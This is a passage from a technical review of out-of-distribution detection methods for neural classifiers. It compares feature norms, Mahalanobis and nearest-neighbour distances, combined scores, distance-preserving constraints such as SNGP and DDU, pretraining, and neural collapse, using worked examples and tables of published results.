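Replacing every weight in the last layer with its sign, +1 or −1, gives a simplified classifier in which a class's logit is the sum of the features with positive weights minus the sum of the others. If no feature is negative and the predicted class has positive weights for exactly the active features, its logit is the sum of all the features, which is their $L_1$ norm. For example, if the features are (3, 0, 2, 0), a class with the signs (+, −, +, −) has a logit of 5, which equals the norm, while a class with the signs (+, +, −, −)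 has a logit of 1. The norm is therefore the maximum logit of the simplified classifier, as long as training has aligned the predicted class's signs with the active features.

This argument does not depend on what the labels mean. When Park and colleagues gave the CIFAR-10 images random labels, the feature norm still separated the training images from unfamiliar ones. It separated new CIFAR-10 images from unfamiliar ones only when the labels grouped similar images together. When all images had the same label, the norm did not separate CIFAR-10 images from unfamiliar ones at all.

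On larger networks, the evidence that unfamiliar images have short vectors is much weaker. In Park and colleagues' own results, the plain $L_1$ norm reached an average AUROC of 92.4% for a CIFAR-10 network but only 58.0% for an ImageNet one. They improved it by dividing by the number of active features, which gives their *negative-aware norm* (NAN):

$$\mathrm{NAN}(\varphi) = \frac{\lVert\varphi\rVert_1}{\text{number of nonzero features}} .$$

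The feature vectors (4, 4, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) have the same $L_1$ norm, 8, but their NANs are 4 and 2. On ImageNet, replacing the $L_1$ norm with NAN raised the AUROC from 58.0% to 92.3%. Familiar images evidently activate fewer features, but more strongly. This is compatible with the counts by Dietterich and Guyer, who found fewer active features for unfamiliar images at every threshold except the lowest.

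Müller and Hein contradict the general claim. In the pretrained ImageNet networks they examined, NINCO photographs often had larger feature norms than ImageNet images, while noise images tended to have smaller ones. They attribute the earlier findings mostly to simple networks and very long training. In *COSTARR*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) also conclude that feature norms follow no consistent pattern. They point to PostMax, an earlier method that divides the maximum logit by the feature norm because unfamiliar images had larger norms in the networks it was developed on.

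These results are consistent if whether unfamiliar inputs have short feature vectors depends on both the image and the network. Blank and noisy images have short vectors in most of the networks tested. Photographs of unknown classes have short vectors in small networks with few classes, but may have longer ones in large ImageNet networks. The choice of layer also matters. Yu, Shin and colleagues (2023) report in *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-Distribution Detection* that the norm from an earlier block of the network can be a better indicator of unfamiliar inputs than the norm from the last block.

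An average can also hide the images that a detector gets wrong. In SwinV2-B, a large share of the NINCO images had fairly short feature vectors, and using the Mahalanobis distance systematically led to those images being accepted as in-distribution.

### Combining logits and distances

Distances tend to fail on inputs with small feature norms, while logits tend to fail on inputs with large ones. In the two-class example, the blank image has a small distance, but its maximum logit of 0.6 is far below the 4 of a typical class B image. An input with the features (100, 0) has a maximum logit of 200 and a confidence of almost 1, but its distance to the nearer mean is 2,025.

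The simplest combination uses two thresholds and flags any input whose maximum logit is too low or whose distance is too large. If each threshold accepts 97.5% of familiar images, the pair accepts at least 95%. In the example, this catches both the blank image and the far input. However, each threshold has to be looser than it would be alone, so the pair misses some inputs that a single score would catch.

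Park and colleagues combine the two kinds of information by dividing a distance by NAN. In the example, the blank image has a NAN of 0.3, so its score rises from 0.75 to 2.5. The class A image at (15, 0) has a NAN of 15, so its score falls from 6.25 to 0.42, which correctly places it below the blank image.

They tested this on a contrastively trained ResNet-50 and a CIFAR-10 network. The two distances were the nearest-neighbour distance and SSD, a variant of the Mahalanobis distance that uses clusters found without class labels. The table gives the FPR@95.

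| Score | ImageNet vs plants (iNaturalist) | ImageNet vs textures | ImageNet, average of four sets | CIFAR-10, average of five sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAN | 15.9 | 43.5 | 31.6 | 30.1 |
| Nearest neighbour | 38.3 | 19.3 | 44.4 | 27.0 |
| SSD | 37.8 | 11.6 | 42.9 | 29.9 |
| Nearest neighbour ÷ NAN | – | – | 29.3 | 25.1 |
| SSD ÷ NAN | – | – | 27.5 | 24.3 |

NAN is much better on iNaturalist and the distances are much better on textures, so they miss different images. Park and colleagues explain the result on textures by noting that NAN is a form of classifier confidence and can be overconfident on very unfamiliar inputs. On average, both combinations outperform the methods they combine.

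Whether a distance divided by NAN still detects far inputs depends on which distance is used. Along a ray, NAN eventually grows in proportion to $\alpha$ and the original Mahalanobis distance in proportion to $\alpha^2$, so their quotient grows without limit. A distance between normalised features never exceeds 2, so dividing it by NAN drives the score towards zero, and the far input eventually scores as more familiar than any training image.

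Dividing by a norm also assumes that the norm either rises or falls with familiarity. Park and colleagues treat a long feature vector as a sign of familiarity, while PostMax treats it as a sign of unfamiliarity. Each method did well in its own tests, but an operator cannot assume that either will suit a different network. Using two separate thresholds avoids this assumption, though a low maximum logit still counts as a warning.

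Rabinowitz and colleagues give another reason to combine the two. Many of a class's weights in the last layer are close to zero, so unusual values in the corresponding features barely affect its logit. Their score for an image has two parts:

1. They join the feature vector to the vector of weighted features for the predicted class, and take the cosine similarity between the result and its average over that class's training images. They rescale this to lie between 0 and 1.
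2. They multiply it by the maximum logit, also rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

One test on a large transformer compared 40 familiar images of one class with the 40 unfamiliar images that the network most confidently assigned to that class. The average logits, 8.96 for the familiar images and 8.14 for the unfamiliar ones, were hard to tell apart, but the average combined scores were 0.647 and 0.369.

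The evaluation measure rewards both rejecting unfamiliar images and classifying familiar ones correctly, and a perfect score is 1. With NINCO as the unfamiliar data, the method scored 0.699 on a ResNet-50, compared with 0.625 for the maximum logit and 0.664 for softmax confidence. Leaving out the logit lowered the score only to 0.690, so most of the improvement over logit-based scores came from the cosine similarity to the class average. The logit is still useful for blank images, because cosine similarity ignores the length of the feature vector.

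However, this method does not protect against far inputs. In the small ReLU network, an input with features (10, 0) has a cosine similarity of 1 to class A, as it does with the plain cosine score, and its rescaled logit is capped at 1. The input therefore gets the highest possible familiarity score.

Combining logits with distances brought moderate gains on the 44 networks in *Mahalanobis++*. NNGuide, which uses nearest neighbours to correct overconfident logits, averaged an FPR@95 of 44.8%, compared with 48.9% for the nearest-neighbour distance and 53.0% for energy. ViM adds the energy to a distance from the directions in which the training features vary most. It reached 41.9%, barely better than the plain Mahalanobis distance at 42.5%, and the normalised Mahalanobis distance did better than both without using logits. Covering blank and far inputs is therefore a stronger reason to combine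 scores than the average results for photographs.

No combination of logit and feature scores helps when an unfamiliar input has both ordinary logits and ordinary features. Dietterich and Guyer describe a photograph that contains a familiar object next to an unfamiliar one. The familiar object activates its usual features, so the maximum logit is high. If the unfamiliar object activates few features, the feature vector also stays close to the mean of the familiar class.

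## Unfamiliar inputs whose features land near a class mean

Suppose the example network receives a second input variable, $x_2$, that is unrelated to the classes. Using $x_2$ would not help the network classify the training data, so the features stay as they were. The input (1, 1000) has the features (1, 0), which are exactly the mean of class A. Its Mahalanobis distance is 0 and its confidence is 0.982, as for a typical member of the class, even if $x_2$ never exceeded 3 in the training data.

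van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, use this input to show how classification can work against OOD detection. A classifier has to keep what separates its classes and may discard everything else, including whatever would reveal that an input is unfamiliar. They call the result feature collapse, which is another name for feature overlap. A blank image passes because its features are small, but here the features have an ordinary length and direction, so normalising them changes nothing.

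The guarantee for rays does not help much either. Scaling the whole input to (10, 10000) moves the features to (10, 0) and raises the distance to 324, but increasing $x_2$ alone does not change the features.

No better score can fix this, and the argument takes two lines:

1. If $\varphi(x) = \varphi(x')$, then $s(\varphi(x)) = s(\varphi(x'))$ for every score $s$ computed from the features.
2. Any threshold on $s$ therefore accepts both inputs or flags both.

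Since the network computes the logits from the features, this covers logit-based scores too.

The features of familiar and unfamiliar inputs usually overlap only partly. Let $o$ be the area shared by their two densities, from 0 if they don't overlap to 1 if they are identical. For any region of feature space, the shares of familiar and unfamiliar inputs inside it differ by at most $1 - o$. A detector that accepts 95% of familiar inputs therefore accepts at least a share $o - 0.05$ of unfamiliar ones. If $o$ is 0.5, the FPR@95 is at least 45% for any score computed from these features.

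### Dogs with the features of cats

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* shows this overlap in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 images of airplanes, cats and trucks. The network classified 95% of test images correctly. The researchers then gave it pictures of dogs and plotted the features along the two directions in which they varied most. The dogs covered almost the same area as the cats, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Many of the features that distinguish a cat from a truck also fit a dog, and the network's training didn't require it to tell cats from dogs.

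The experiment doesn't show whether another score could have done better. Features that overlap in a plot of two directions may differ in the other 510, and the Mahalanobis distance sometimes fails for reasons other than overlap. Still, overlap would produce an AUROC this low.

Cats and dogs look alike, but a network can mistake an unfamiliar input for a known class without such a visible resemblance. The researchers also trained LeNet-5, a very small convolutional network, on automobiles and trucks. It classified dogs as trucks with high confidence, nearly indistinguishable from its confidence for real trucks. Results from a network this small are weak evidence about current ones, but they show that a network can represent two inputs similarly for reasons a person would not guess.

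### How much overlap larger networks have

To estimate the overlap in larger networks, the researchers used two ResNets and two vision transformers trained on ImageNet. For each network and each set of unfamiliar images, they trained a linear classifier to tell familiar features from unfamiliar ones, then measured its AUROC on held-out images. The classifier learns from examples of the unfamiliar images, which a real detector doesn't have. The researchers treat the gap between its AUROC and 100% as error that no feature-based score can remove.

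The gap shrank slowly as networks grew. The largest of the twelve networks in a second comparison was a ViT-G/14 pretrained with DINOv2, which learns from unlabeled images. It still had a gap of over 5 points on ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from classes outside ImageNet's 1,000. If the best possible score had an AUROC of exactly 95%, the overlap $o$ would be between 0.10 and 0.32.

But a linear classifier does not give a true upper bound. Suppose the familiar features lie in two tight clusters at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the unfamiliar ones lie at (0.5, 0.5). Any linear score places the midpoint halfway between the two clusters, so its AUROC is 50%, while the distance to the nearest class mean separates familiar from unfamiliar features perfectly. In this example, the method would indicate complete overlap even though the familiar and unfamiliar features do not overlap.

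The paper rightly calls the linear classifier only a "proxy" for the best possible performance, but then describes the gap as irreducible. A linear classifier is usually much stronger with hundreds of features than with two. It is also trained on a limited number of examples, which can only widen the gap. The 5 points are therefore best read as an upper estimate of the loss from overlap, like the 7.4 points in the 2021 breakdown of causes.

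The estimate also applies only to the features of the last hidden layer. Earlier layers may still contain information that later layers discard, which is one reason combining distances from several layers helped Lee and colleagues.

### Directions that help and directions that get in the way

Even where the features differ, detection depends on using the differences that matter. The researchers ran a principal component analysis on familiar and unfamiliar features together to find the directions of greatest variance. They kept the leading 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever gave the Mahalanobis distance its highest AUROC. This raised the AUROC by over 10 points on average. For the two vision transformers, it closed nearly all of the gap to the linear classifier.

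A detector in use could not make this choice, because the best directions depend on the unfamiliar images. On one of the transformers, the 32 directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD made the distance considerably worse at detecting textures and the plants and animals of iNaturalist. Two existing scores, ViM and the relative Mahalanobis distance, are designed to discount unhelpful directions using only familiar data. The relative Mahalanobis distance compares the distance to a class with the distance to the training data as a whole. On the transformers, neither score improved much on the plain distance, and some results were worse.

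Some of the 10 points may still be attainable without unfamiliar images. The paper's distance uses the original features, and when Kim and Yoon tested other ImageNet networks, normalising the features raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance from 80.2% to 87.8%.

A related experiment shows that detection depends only loosely on how well a model fits the familiar data. The experiment used a Gaussian model of a ResNet-50's features and gradually replaced its covariance with the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike. As the covariance changed, the model fitted familiar images less and less well but detected ImageNet-OOD images better and better.

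### Making features preserve distances

If overlap arises because training lets the network discard differences between inputs, one remedy is to forbid that. A two-sided Lipschitz condition (also called bi-Lipschitz) requires, for all inputs $x$ and $x'$,

$$L_1\,\lVert x - x'\rVert \;\le\; \lVert \varphi(x)-\varphi(x')\rVert \;\le\; L_2\,\lVert x-x'\rVert, \qquad 0 < L_1 \le L_2 .$$

The lower bound prevents different inputs from receiving the same features. If an input is at least $r$ from every training example, its features are at least $L_1 r$ from theirs. With $L_1 = 0.1$, the features of (1, 1000) would have to lie almost 100 away from those of any training example. The upper bound prevents tiny changes in the input from moving the features far. Such large movements would make familiar images look unfamiliar and hurt accuracy on new ones.

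Van Amersfoort and colleagues use this idea in DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification), a radial basis function network that works in feature space. Each class has a centre, and its score $K_c$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the features move away from that centre. To keep the features sensitive to the input, they add a penalty to the loss:

$$\lambda\Big(\big\lVert \nabla_x \textstyle\sum_c K_c(x)\big\rVert^2 - 1\Big)^2 .$$

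The two-sided penalty pulls the slope of the summed scores towards 1, whether the slope is too steep or too shallow. A one-sided penalty, which discourages only steep slopes, worked clearly worse on a toy dataset of two crescents. This makes sense because a constant function avoids the one-sided penalty even though it gives every input the same output.

However, the two-sided penalty does not guarantee the lower bound. The summed scores can have a slope of 1 along the example's first variable and still not depend on $x_2$. Van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledge this gap and call their explanation of why the penalty works speculative.

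The penalty is also hard to train with. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that DUQ failed to reach reasonable quality on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet with a ResNet-50 and that the researchers switched to another constraint. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) drops the penalty and builds DUQ on a network that satisfies both bounds by design.

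That other constraint is spectral normalisation, which Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, use in their method SNGP. It shrinks a layer's weight matrix whenever the matrix could stretch a vector by more than a set factor. They apply it to residual networks, whose blocks add a learned change $g(x)$ to their input. If $g$ never stretches distances by more than a factor $a < 1$, the triangle inequality gives

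$$(1-a)\,\lVert x-x'\rVert \;\le\; \big\lVert \big(x+g(x)\big)-\big(x'+g(x')\big)\big\rVert \;\le\; (1+a)\,\lVert x-x'\rVert .$$

The skip connection carries the difference between the two inputs forward, and $g$ is too weak to cancel it.

The guarantee weakens quickly with depth because the factors multiply. With $a = 0.5$ and 12 blocks, the network may shrink a distance by a factor of 4,096 or stretch it by a factor of about 130. The lower bound also cannot hold for all possible images. A CIFAR image has 3,072 pixel values, and the Wide ResNet common in these studies has 640 features. No continuous function can map all such images to so few features without giving some different images the same features. At best, the bound holds on a much smaller set, such as natural images. Liu and colleagues argue that a large reduction in dimension can approximately preserve distances, but their proof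 covers only the residual blocks.

SNGP replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty rises as features move away from those of the training data. DDU, by Mukhoti and colleagues, combines softmax entropy with feature density. It also uses spectral normalisation but keeps the ordinary last layer. *probly* (2026), a software library for uncertainty estimation, includes both DUQ and DDU.

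### Whether the constraint improves detection

Mukhoti and colleagues compared the three methods on Wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives the AUROC, averaged over 25 runs.

| Method | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy, ordinary network | 94.4 | 89.4 | 88.4 |
| DUQ | 93.7 | 85.9 | 86.8 |
| SNGP | 94.0 | 91.1 | 90.0 |
| DDU | 97.9 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
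| Softmax entropy, five averaged networks | 97.7 | 92.1 | 90.1 |

DDU does best among the single networks and about as well as five networks averaged together. DUQ does worse than the ordinary softmax on all three sets, so constraining the network and measuring feature distances does not guarantee an improvement. The table has no row for a Gaussian density on an unconstrained network, so it does not show how much of DDU's advantage comes from the constraint.

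Other comparisons change the architecture along with the constraint. In Mukhoti and colleagues' test with handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, the feature densities of the two datasets overlapped in a LeNet and a VGG-16, which have no skip connections, but not in a ResNet-18 with spectral normalisation.

The most dramatic result in this literature has the same problem. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) reports AUROC for distinguishing CIFAR-10 from house numbers. With a Gaussian process as the output layer, it was 95.9% with the constraint and 49.8% without it. But the constrained network was a Wide ResNet and the unconstrained one was a VGG-19. A second kind of Gaussian process layer on the same two architectures gave 95.8% with the constraint and 87.6% without it, so much of the first drop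 depended on the output layer.

The paper explains why such a layer can make overlap worse. The layer's training loss includes the log determinant of a matrix of similarities between training features. That term gets smaller as the features move closer to a single line, so training directly pushes them together.

In a cleaner comparison, Liu and colleagues trained BERT, a transformer language model, to sort chatbot requests into 150 kinds, then tested it on requests that belonged to none of them.

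| Version of the same network | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.7% |
| Spectral normalisation only | 92.2% |
| Gaussian process only | 94.1% |
| Both (SNGP) | 96.9% |

Here the constraint adds 2.5 points with an ordinary output layer and 2.8 with the Gaussian process. This is good evidence that the constraint can help, though the gain is far smaller than the 46 points in the comparison of two architectures.

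### Pixel distance and irrelevant features

The condition preserves distance between inputs, but distance between images is a poor measure of how much their content differs. Suppose a 32 × 32 grey-scale image is filled with vertical black and white stripes, each one pixel wide. Shifting the stripes sideways by one pixel changes every pixel between 0 and 1, a Euclidean distance of 32. Replacing a 5 × 5 patch, which could hold a small unfamiliar object, changes the image by a distance of at most 5. A network that preserved these distances would change its features much more for the shift than for the object.

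Van Amersfoort and colleagues use a network to extract features because they consider distance in input space "less meaningful" for images. Liu and colleagues argue that the two bounds together favour a meaningful distance, since the upper bound keeps the features from being sensitive to meaningless pixel noise and the lower bound keeps them from being insensitive to meaningful changes. This may happen to some degree in practice, but the proof does not support it. A skip connection passes on the pixel values themselves, so the distance that the proof shows to be preserved is pixel distance.

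Some differences between inputs should also disappear from the features. Whether a detector should flag (1, 1000) depends on what $x_2$ is. Van Amersfoort and colleagues contrast an abnormal medical measurement, which a doctor would want to know about, with the surface temperature of a distant planet, which is irrelevant. The labels are the same in both cases, so the network cannot learn from them whether $x_2$ matters. A designer who knows that a difference is irrelevant can build the network to discard it, as convolutional layers do with an object's position, but this deliberately weakens the lower bound.

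In *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods*, Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann (2023) tested the remedy on two classifiers, the density-based one from *Natural Posterior Network* and a constrained Gaussian process. They compared networks with no constraint, with residual connections, and with the full two-sided condition. The condition reduced overlap, mostly because of the residual connections. It improved detection on the simpler datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-100 or on Camelyon, a set of tissue images.

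The constraint also made the classifiers less accurate on altered versions of familiar images. After training on ordinary MNIST, the constrained networks did worse on coloured digits. Charpentier and colleagues suggest that the constraint forces the features to encode colour, which is irrelevant to identifying the digit. One would expect keeping irrelevant differences to reduce accuracy in this way, and the loss matters to anyone who needs the classifier to work with a new camera or scanner.

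They also tried to keep information by training the network to reconstruct the input from its features. Some features still collapsed completely in toy examples, and detection did not improve. The classifiers trained on MNIST became more accurate on coloured digits, but this gain did not carry over to CIFAR-100.

### Broad pretraining

A network that had learned to tell cats from dogs would have kept the features that the three-class network discarded. Pretraining on many kinds of image tends to preserve more differences between images and, unlike the Lipschitz condition, favours those that matter for recognition.

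Charpentier and colleagues tested this with ResNet-50s trained on CIFAR-100. Pretraining on ImageNet raised the Gaussian process's detection score, averaged over five unfamiliar datasets, from 80.0 to 90.2, and its accuracy from 72.4% to 82.4%. It raised the density-based classifier's detection score from 85.8 to 89.1. Pretraining on only a tenth of CIFAR-100 lowered both detection scores. The two-sided condition made no significant difference on this dataset.

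Some of the benefit of pretraining may come from earlier exposure to the unfamiliar classes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* compared 54 networks, some of them pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection that is also the source of the ImageNet-OOD images. The pretrained networks detected ImageNet-OOD much better than others of nearly the same accuracy, but they had learned about the unfamiliar classes before being fine-tuned on the familiar ones. Such pretraining is useful to an operator whose unfamiliar inputs resemble something in the pretraining data, but the result probably overstates how well the network would detect a kind of object that is missing from both the pretraining and fine-tuning data.

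Pretraining still leaves a high error rate. On ImageNet-OOD, softmax confidence had an FPR@95 of 77.4% with a standard ResNet-50 and 56.2% with the ViT-G/14. The evidence favours pretraining for photographs, but distance-preserving networks still make sense where no suitable pretraining data exist and the input variables have a natural scale, as in some tables of measurements.

### Whether tighter class clusters help

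Long training changes the geometry of the features in a way called *neural collapse*. Kim and Yoon, who credit the discovery to Papyan and colleagues, list four parts. As training continues past the point where the network makes no errors on its training data:

- the features of each class shrink towards a single point, the class mean;
- the class means, measured from their common centre, approach equal lengths and equal angles, with a cosine of $-1/(K-1)$ between any two of $K$ classes;
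- the weight vectors of the last layer line up with these centred means;
- the network's prediction becomes the class with the nearest mean.

Despite its name, neural collapse is different from feature collapse. Neural collapse brings together the features of training inputs from the same class, as a classifier should, whereas feature collapse places the features of unfamiliar inputs among them.

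Tighter clusters could make unfamiliar inputs easier or harder to detect. If an unfamiliar input stays 0.5 away from a class mean while the variance of that class falls from 0.25 to 0.01, its squared Mahalanobis distance rises from 1 to 25. But the training that removes differences within a class may also remove the differences that kept the unfamiliar input away from the mean, in which case unfamiliar inputs overlap more with the class even though its cluster is tighter.

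Kim and Yoon's method, MahaVar, makes use of the geometry. A familiar image should be close to one class mean and far from all the others, so its distances to the different classes should vary a lot. An unfamiliar image tends to be about equally far from all of them. The method computes the Mahalanobis distances $d_c$ on normalised features and scores how unusual an input is by

$$\min_c d_c(x) \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{Var}_c\big[d_c(x)\big],$$

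where the number $\beta$ sets the weight of the variance.

An example with three classes shows what the variance adds. Suppose collapse is complete, the centred class means have length 1 and lie 120 degrees apart in a plane, and every feature vector also has length 1.

| Position of the features | Squared distances to the three means | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| At the mean of class 1 | 0, 3, 3 | 2 |
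| Halfway between classes 1 and 2 | 1, 1, 4 | 2 |
| At right angles to the plane | 2, 2, 2 | 0 |

For $K$ classes in this ideal geometry, the variance is $4\lVert P\varphi\rVert^2/(K-1)$, where $P\varphi$ is the projection of the feature vector onto the span of the class means. The variance therefore detects only features that point outside that span. Kim and Yoon prove a similar result for partial collapse, assuming that familiar features stay within the span. An unfamiliar input whose features coincide with a class mean gets the same score as a familiar input whose features equal that mean.

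Its gains are consistent but small:

| Familiar data | Normalised Mahalanobis, AUROC / FPR@95 | MahaVar, AUROC / FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.8 / 49.6 | 91.1 / 45.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 82.8 / 70.3 | 83.8 / 68.0 |
| ImageNet | 87.8 / 47.4 | 88.6 / 44.7 |

The variance alone had an AUROC of only 59.9% on ImageNet. Kim and Yoon also chose $\beta$ using validation images that included unfamiliar ones, which an operator may not have.

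The ViT-B result supports this explanation. A thousand class means at equal angles need at least 999 dimensions, and the ViT-B tested has 768 features. The variance raised its AUROC by 0.3 points, compared with 1.2 for each of the other two ImageNet networks, which have enough features. These results show that a detector can exploit the geometry of a trained classifier, but not that pushing a network further towards collapse would improve detection, because the experiments never varied the amount of collapse.

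Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, varied how tightly features cluster by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without CenterLoss, which penalises the distance between features and their class centre. With the penalty, the ratio of the spread between classes to the spread within them rose from 2.5 to 7.5. Accuracy rose slightly, from 93.1% to 93.4%, but the average AUROC over house numbers, CIFAR-100 classes and noise fell from 0.9483 to 0.9366. Ray suggests that the penalty leaves less room between the clusters for unfamiliar inputs, or that it makes the covariance hard to invert reliably.

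The evidence for harm is weak. Each figure comes from a single training run. Over five runs with the penalty, the average AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.0085, so two runs of the same method would typically differ by about 0.012, as much as the reported effect. The final score also comes from a small network that combines the Mahalanobis distance with cosine similarity and softmax entropy, rather than from the distance alone, and this network was trained on noise and 5,000 of the house-number images. Ray tested neither explanation directly, and the rise in the ratio from 2.5 to 7.5 fits poorly with the first. The result is a reason not to assume that tighter clusters help, but determining whether they hurt would take repeated runs on more datasets.
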